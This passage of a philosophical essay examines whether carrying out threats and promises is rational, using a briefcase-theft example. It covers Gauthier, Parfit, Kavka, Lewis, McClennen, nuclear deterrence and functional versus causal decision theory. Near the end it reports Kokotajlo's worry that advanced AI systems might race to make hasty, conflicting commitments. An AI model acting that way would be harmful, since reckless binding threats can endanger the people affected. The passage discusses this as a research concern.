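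MacIntosh's solution brings the two theories together. He argues that a person should change his preferences if having different ones would better serve those he has now. After the change, retaliating would serve his new preferences. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, applies this to promises too, so that a person should come to care more about keeping his word than about his original goals. This is very like Frank's account, except that MacIntosh's agent has to change his preferences for a reason, while Frank's Jones simply has a temper.

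### Promises, threats and Gauthier's change of mind

Promises and threats are less alike than they have seemed so far. The farmer who returns help does so after the arrangement has worked. His harvest is in, and even after working in return he is better off than if he had made no promise. But a threat has to be carried out only when it has failed. If Jones goes to court, Smith already has the briefcase, and the threat has gained Jones nothing.

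In 1984 Gauthier thought that this made no difference. His paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* concerned nuclear retaliation. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, it runs as follows:

1. Sincerely intending to retaliate can be the best option, because it makes an attack less likely.
2. An intention that is the best one to form is a rational intention.
3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
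4. Retaliating must therefore be rational, even though it does only harm once the attack has come.

The conclusion holds only if the sole change in circumstances is that the threat has failed, which the agent had allowed for. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. But David Lewis rejected the inference in *Devils Bargains*. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculations made sense only if some precommitment ensures that the threat will be carried out.

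Applied to Jones, the 1984 argument depends on the odds before any theft. Suppose thieves always rob an owner who would let the matter drop, but a sincere intention to prosecute deters nine in ten. Forming that intention is rational because it lowers Jones's expected loss from $200 to $30. If Smith is the one in ten who steals anyway, it is rational for Jones to go to court, even though he loses another $100.

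The view has alarming consequences in other cases. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two men on a desert island, one of whom uses bomb threats to enslave the other. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition it was rational to acquire, the second man should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later revised his view.

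In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier explains what he had come to think was wrong with his defence of deterrence. Someone who issues a threat believes that threatening is his best course. If the threat fails, he learns that he was wrong, and carrying it out would disregard what he has learned. A farmer who receives the help he was promised does not learn that he chose the wrong course.

He therefore proposes a new test. When the time comes to act on a commitment, a person should honour it only if things will then go at least as well as they would have gone had he made no commitment at all. The test allows that a different commitment might have been better. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have let go for $50 should still pay, provided that having it for $100 is better than not having it.

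Jones fails this test. Going to court would cost him $300, whereas if he had made no threat he would have lost only the $200 briefcase. So it is irrational for him to prosecute. Knowing this beforehand, he cannot sincerely threaten to, so Smith steals the briefcase.

It isn't clear that Gauthier had a good reason for the change. By 1994 he was judging commitments partly by how they happened to turn out, but losing a favourable bet does not show that placing it was a mistake. He recognised that this rules out some useful promises too. In his example, returning your help will leave me with 8 if I am lucky and 0 if I am not, and the probability that I am lucky is 0.8. Without your help I would have 5. My expected payoff from promising and keeping the promise is 6.4, so promising looks worthwhile. But if I am unlucky, I should break my word under his test. You foresee this and expect only 8 from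 helping me, against 9 from keeping to yourself, so you do not help.

To accommodate some of these cases, Gauthier lets a commitment be part of a wider policy. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating against every competitor that cuts prices. One act of retaliation loses money, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier then applies the same test to the policy as a whole, which still rules out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose more if carried out than the policy had gained.

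Gauthier counts the benefits a policy has already brought, so prosecuting can be rational for Jones even though he is leaving town. Suppose he has had a policy of prosecuting for years, and it has already saved him from one theft of this size. Prosecuting now leaves him $300 down overall, whereas without the policy he would have let two thefts go and lost $400. At these costs, the policy saves money if it prevents more than one theft in three, the same threshold as for a committed victim whose uncommitted neighbours are always robbed. If going to court cost a week's pay, $1,500, the policy would need to have prevented at least seven earlier thefts. Jones may have trouble applying this test because he has no record of the thefts his policy prevented.

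## After the theft, is it rational to press charges?

Smith has taken the briefcase, so the threat to prosecute has failed. Jones has lost $200, and a day in court would raise his loss to $300. He is about to leave town, so losing the extra $100 would do nothing for his reputation. Pressing charges is still rational under Gauthier's 1984 argument, but usually not under his 1994 test.

We can ask whether it was rational for Jones to acquire a readiness to prosecute, whether it is rational for him to have it, and whether it is rational for him to act on it now. These questions can have different answers. If a hypnotist had charged him $500 for a vengeful temper, buying it to protect a $200 briefcase would have been a mistake, however useful the temper was. If he was born with the temper, the first question does not arise. And even if the temper protected him before the theft, it is only a burden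 once Smith has robbed him.

Distinguishing the disposition to prosecute from the act of prosecuting answers the complaint in The New York Review of Books that Frank shifts between two senses of "rational", but it does not settle whether the act is rational if the disposition is. Dworkin agrees with Gauthier that it is, and names Gregory Kavka and David Lewis as philosophers who judge the threat and its execution separately.

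If Jones is still furious, going to court at least gives him something he wants. Pressing charges is harder to justify as rational if he cares only about money, or if his anger has cooled by the morning of the hearing.

### Why the act may stay irrational

Parfit first gave his main example in 1984 and named it after Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill the man's children one by one. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber does best to leave. Taking the drug is plainly rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally, such as by burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

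Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they help to convince the robber. In 2001 Parfit ruled out that reply by supposing that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy behaviour achieves nothing further. On Gauthier's view the behaviour would still be rational, because it comes from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and he seems right.

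He also explains how one can approve of a policy without approving of the acts it leads to. The policy works through Jones's disposition to prosecute, and the prosecutions themselves are unwelcome side effects. If Smith stays away, he does so because he expects Jones to prosecute, and actually going to court adds nothing to that deterrent.

Gauthier's side can answer that a person who would always decline to prosecute when the time came never had the disposition. Parfit accepts something close to this. If Jones can change his dispositions, he cannot act rationally at every point. Either he fails to acquire a useful readiness to prosecute, or he acquires it and may one day go to court at a loss. Parfit concludes that Jones should accept the second kind of irrationality because it is less bad for him.

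Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, reached the same verdict about nuclear retaliation. He thought one could consistently approve of the intention and condemn the act, because they are different things done at different times. He also considered an objection that bears directly on Frank, which is that to give yourself a real intention, you would have to give yourself a desire that moves you to carry it out, so carrying it out would serve one of your desires. Lewis replied that if the new desire does not fit with the rest of what you want, the act is rational only in a minimal sense.

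By that standard, the answer depends on the angry person. Going to court may serve a man's desires as a whole if he has hated being cheated all his life and is glad to feel that way, but not if he will regret the lost wages by evening.

### Can a calculating person intend to prosecute?

So far we have assumed that Jones is simply ready to prosecute. If he is calm and calculating, he would have to make himself ready by deciding to be, and Kavka doubted that anyone could do this.

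In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will reach your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

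You would gladly drink the toxin if you had to, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you sick, so you cannot seriously plan to drink. Planning to form the intention now and change your mind later also fails, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

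Jones is in a similar position before the theft. He has a good reason to intend to prosecute, but he can foresee that he will have no good reason to do so after the theft. If Kavka is right, Jones cannot form the intention through willpower, and Smith, who can follow the same reasoning, will not be deterred.

Five years earlier, Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, had described the ways around this. A defender whose threat nobody believes can hand control of the punishment to a machine or to someone who badly wants to inflict it. Kavka added a third option, the defender's own future self, changed so that he will be willing to carry out the threat. Outside influences, such as a re-education programme, would have to make this change, because a rational person cannot become willing just by resolving to.

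This suggests why Frank relies on emotion. His Jones doesn't have to persuade himself to prosecute. He can predict that he will be angry enough to go to court, much as he can predict that he will be hungry by noon. He is already the vengeful agent whom Kavka's defender has to find or create.

Edward McClennen thought that a rational person could do more by resolve than Kavka allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes problems in which each choice in a series looks sensible but the series turns out badly, as when a person keeps planning to save for retirement but keeps spending instead. The saver's preferences shift as each temptation comes near, whereas Jones would rather lose $200 than $300 both before and after the theft. His trouble arises because Smith can foresee what he will choose.

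In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen compared ways of handling such problems. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and picks the best plan he will then be willing to follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even where he would choose something else if he were deciding afresh. If others know which kind of chooser Jones is, a sophisticated Jones has to pay for some device to bind himself, while a resolute Jones gets the same protection free. McClennen takes this as a reason to count resoluteness as rational, since a standard of rationality that predictably leaves people worse off needs some defence.

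McClennen's critics reply that a rational agent could never have followed the resolute plan, because when the time comes he will choose as if starting afresh. This is Kavka's point again, and it begs the question against McClennen if it assumes that rational agents always start afresh. But the difference between promises and threats is a problem for McClennen too. One of his arguments is that a person's earlier and later selves can both gain by cooperating. A Jones whose threat has failed has not shared in the gains from the plan, unlike a later self who has received the million dollars.

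### Nuclear retaliation

Kavka's 1978 paper was mainly about morality, and his central case was a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka argued that it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. He also argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form it, and so might have a duty to corrupt himself. Jones's threat has the same structure, but carrying it out would punish only the thief.

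Lewis accepted the paradox but denied that it described the actual standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. After a large attack, an American president would not know how much of the country was left, which way the winds were carrying the fallout, or how many enemy weapons remained unfired. A counterattack might be useless, or it might be the only way to stop the war, so nobody would ever knowingly face a choice between pointless vengeance and restraint. Lewis thought that an intention to strike back only when it would be right was frightening enough to deter an attack.

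A similar doubt may protect real owners of briefcases. In Frank's example, Smith knows that a day in court would cost Jones $300. A real thief cannot rule out that the owner has the day off, or that the case will take only an hour. Even a small chance of prosecution can deter a thief, so the owner need not be vengeful to be protected.

Dupuy (2021) is less confident than Lewis. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that only a theory of "existential deterrence" can partly defend the rationality of nuclear threats. His version needs an unusual metaphysics of time in which future events happen necessarily, and he concludes that nuclear deterrence is an ethical abomination within that metaphysics.

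### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Decision theorists have turned the disagreement into rival rules for choosing. Under causal decision theory, the most widely held view among philosophers who study the subject, a rational agent chooses the act that is expected to cause the best results and treats whatever the act cannot affect as fixed. Once Smith has taken the briefcase, nothing Jones does can change that. Prosecuting would cause Jones a further loss of $100, so under this theory he should not press charges.

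The same theory implies that, before the theft, Jones should bind himself to press charges. At the odds used above for Gauthier's 1984 argument, where this deters nine thieves in ten, a binding device saves him an expected $170, so he should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count this kind of spending against causal decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a procedure, and ask which output would have the best results wherever anything depends on that procedure. Two calculators of the same design both show 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, though neither causes the other's result. Similarly, if Smith predicts Jones's decision by going through Jones's reasoning, the decision and the prediction depend on the same procedure, so if its output had been different, both would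 have been different.

Wei Dai had proposed a close relative, updateless decision theory, in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy, covering what to do in each situation it might meet, by asking which policy looks best from the starting point. It then follows the policy without recalculating in the light of what has happened. The two theories agree about Jones:

| | Before the theft | After the theft |
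| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal decision theory | Pay up to $170 to be bound to prosecute | Drop the charges, unless a device has changed the costs |
| Functional or updateless decision theory | Adopt the policy of prosecuting, with no device | Prosecute, and finish at −$300 |

The bottom-right entry depends on how well thieves predict Jones. If they always rob people who wouldn't prosecute, a policy of prosecuting has to deter more than one thief in three to be worthwhile, the same threshold as for a vengeful temper. If Smith predicted perfectly, Jones would have a policy of prosecuting and would never have to use it. But a thief who grabs the briefcase without thinking about its owner would take it whatever Jones's policy was. If all thieves were like that, prosecuting would cost Jones an extra $100 each time and deter no one, so an updateless Jones would let the matter drop.

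The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's secret, and the man would be better off paying than having it revealed. He probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if he had been known as someone who would refuse, but now that he has been, Schwarz thinks refusing just makes his life worse. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. This is true, and a good reason to want to be such a person, but Parfit and Lewis would agree and still call the refusal irrational.

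Schwarz describes a stranger case, in which a man must decide whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a childless follower of causal decision theory. Defenders of the theory can reply that this comparison leaves out everyone who was never born because their fathers reasoned causally. That reply works only if never existing is a loss to someone, which is far from obvious. Jones's case is easier for the theory because he exists either way.

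In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes a case in which sticking to a policy kills you. You must choose between a left-hand box, which is free, and a right-hand box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She has left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right-hand box, so you know the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, even though you will burn to death. MacAskill thinks that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

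The defence is that people who would take the left-hand box almost never see such a note, and save $100 nearly every time. Whether this is persuasive depends on whether one thinks the choice should be judged from the standpoint before the prediction or the one in front of the bomb. When Jones presses charges, he does what MacAskill objects to on a small scale, because he knowingly chooses to lose $300 rather than $200. With so little at stake, this looks more like stubbornness than madness, which may be why the briefcase example is less damaging to the theory than the bomb.

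MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory treats cases very differently when the difference between them seems unimportant. Suppose Smith could predict Jones's behaviour either by thinking through Jones's reasons or by looking at the shape of his face, because asymmetrical faces happen to go with vengeful tempers, and that both methods are equally accurate. Under the theory, Jones should prosecute in the first case but not in the second, because a different decision would not have given him a different face. The best reply is that the difference is real, and that causal decision theory also separates what depends on a choice from what is merely correlated with it. But a human thief's rough guess is neither a copy of Jones's reasoning nor wholly independent of it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no complete account of such dependence, so the theory gives no definite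 answer for many ordinary thefts.

### A lawyer paid in advance

Jones can avoid this problem by making an arrangement beforehand that changes his incentives after a theft. Kavka had to rule out such arrangements because they would solve his toxin puzzle. Otherwise, you could sign a contract to give all your money to your least favourite political party unless you drank the toxin, which would give you an excellent reason to drink it.

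Suppose a lawyer can handle the prosecution without Jones. Jones pays him a $20 fee, leaves a $300 deposit, and tells him to prosecute anyone who steals the briefcase. If nobody has stolen the briefcase by the time Jones leaves town, he gets the deposit back. If somebody has, the lawyer keeps the deposit and takes the case. After a theft, Jones ends up $320 down with his briefcase returned if he lets the lawyer proceed, but $520 down if he calls him off, because he also loses the $200 briefcase. Even a purely calculating Jones would therefore let the case go ahead, and Smith can see that he will.

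If this deters nine thieves in ten, Jones's expected loss is $50, including the lawyer's fee, compared with $200 if he hadn't hired the lawyer. Paying the lawyer was rational, and letting him proceed is too, which leaves decision theorists nothing to disagree about.

Like the contract with the neighbour, this arrangement is weak because the parties can agree to cancel it. If the case would take $250 worth of the lawyer's time, he could offer to drop it and refund $225. He and Jones would both gain, and a thief who expected such a deal would not be deterred. Jones therefore needs a lawyer who has his own reasons to refuse, such as a reputation for carrying out orders. In *Commitment*, Skyrms (2008) discusses an extreme solution to this problem, the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film about nuclear war. Its builders designed it to explode if anyone tampered with it, so that they could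 not disarm it themselves after an attack. In the film it fails to deter the other side because they have not yet told anyone there about it.

The anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier would treat Jones's lawyer and his temper as different kinds of commitment. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, they distinguish objective commitment, in which a person's own action has made the outside consequences of changing course worse, from subjective commitment, in which he values one course more. They reserve "commitment device" for deliberate actions, and they object to Frank's use of it for emotions because it splits a person into a strategist and someone whose feelings the strategist exploits. They also argue that objective commitments make more reliable signals. The prosecution associations, which published lists of their members, fit that claim.

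### When the thief commits first

Everything so far assumes that Smith responds to Jones. But Smith could bind himself too, by becoming someone who steals whatever the consequences. Their policies then combine as follows, with *g* again standing for what the briefcase is worth to Smith and *j* for what jail would cost him:

| | Jones will prosecute | Jones will let it go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith steals only if Jones will let it go | No theft: 0 for both | Jones −$200, Smith +*g* |
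| Smith steals regardless | Jones −$300, Smith −*j* | Jones −$200, Smith +*g* |

If Smith can see that Jones has bound himself to prosecute, Smith does best to stay flexible and not steal the briefcase. If Jones can see that Smith has already bound himself to steal it, prosecuting will not stop the theft, and Jones does best to let it go. Each therefore wants the other to adapt to him. If both bind themselves before either finds out that the other has, Jones loses his day's pay and Smith goes to jail.

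Evolution does not reliably eliminate such commitments. A threat to prosecute at a loss fails what Skyrms calls "modular rationality", the requirement that a strategy be rational at each point where the person using it might have to act on it. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he simulated populations playing a bargaining game like the ultimatum game. Players who gave up their own share to reject unfair offers sometimes survived, because greedy proposers became rare before these players had lost much. In other populations the greedy players prevailed, depending on the starting mix of strategies. This process does not favour threats by owners over threats by thieves.

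Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on risks from artificial intelligence, described the general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents who care about consequences have a reason to commit as early as they can, before others do. They may even prefer not to find out what others have committed to, because if Jones learns that Smith can't be deterred, he will see that he should give way. So they commit hastily, with little information, and some of their commitments conflict. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems might do this with far more at stake.

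Choosing policies instead of acts does not obviously help. An updateless Jones might prosecute even thieves who cannot be deterred, to discourage thieves from making themselves undeterrable. An updateless Smith might likewise steal even from owners who are sure to prosecute, to discourage owners from committing themselves to prosecution. Jones could make an exception for thieves who really cannot be deterred, but then every thief would have a reason to pretend to be undeterrable.
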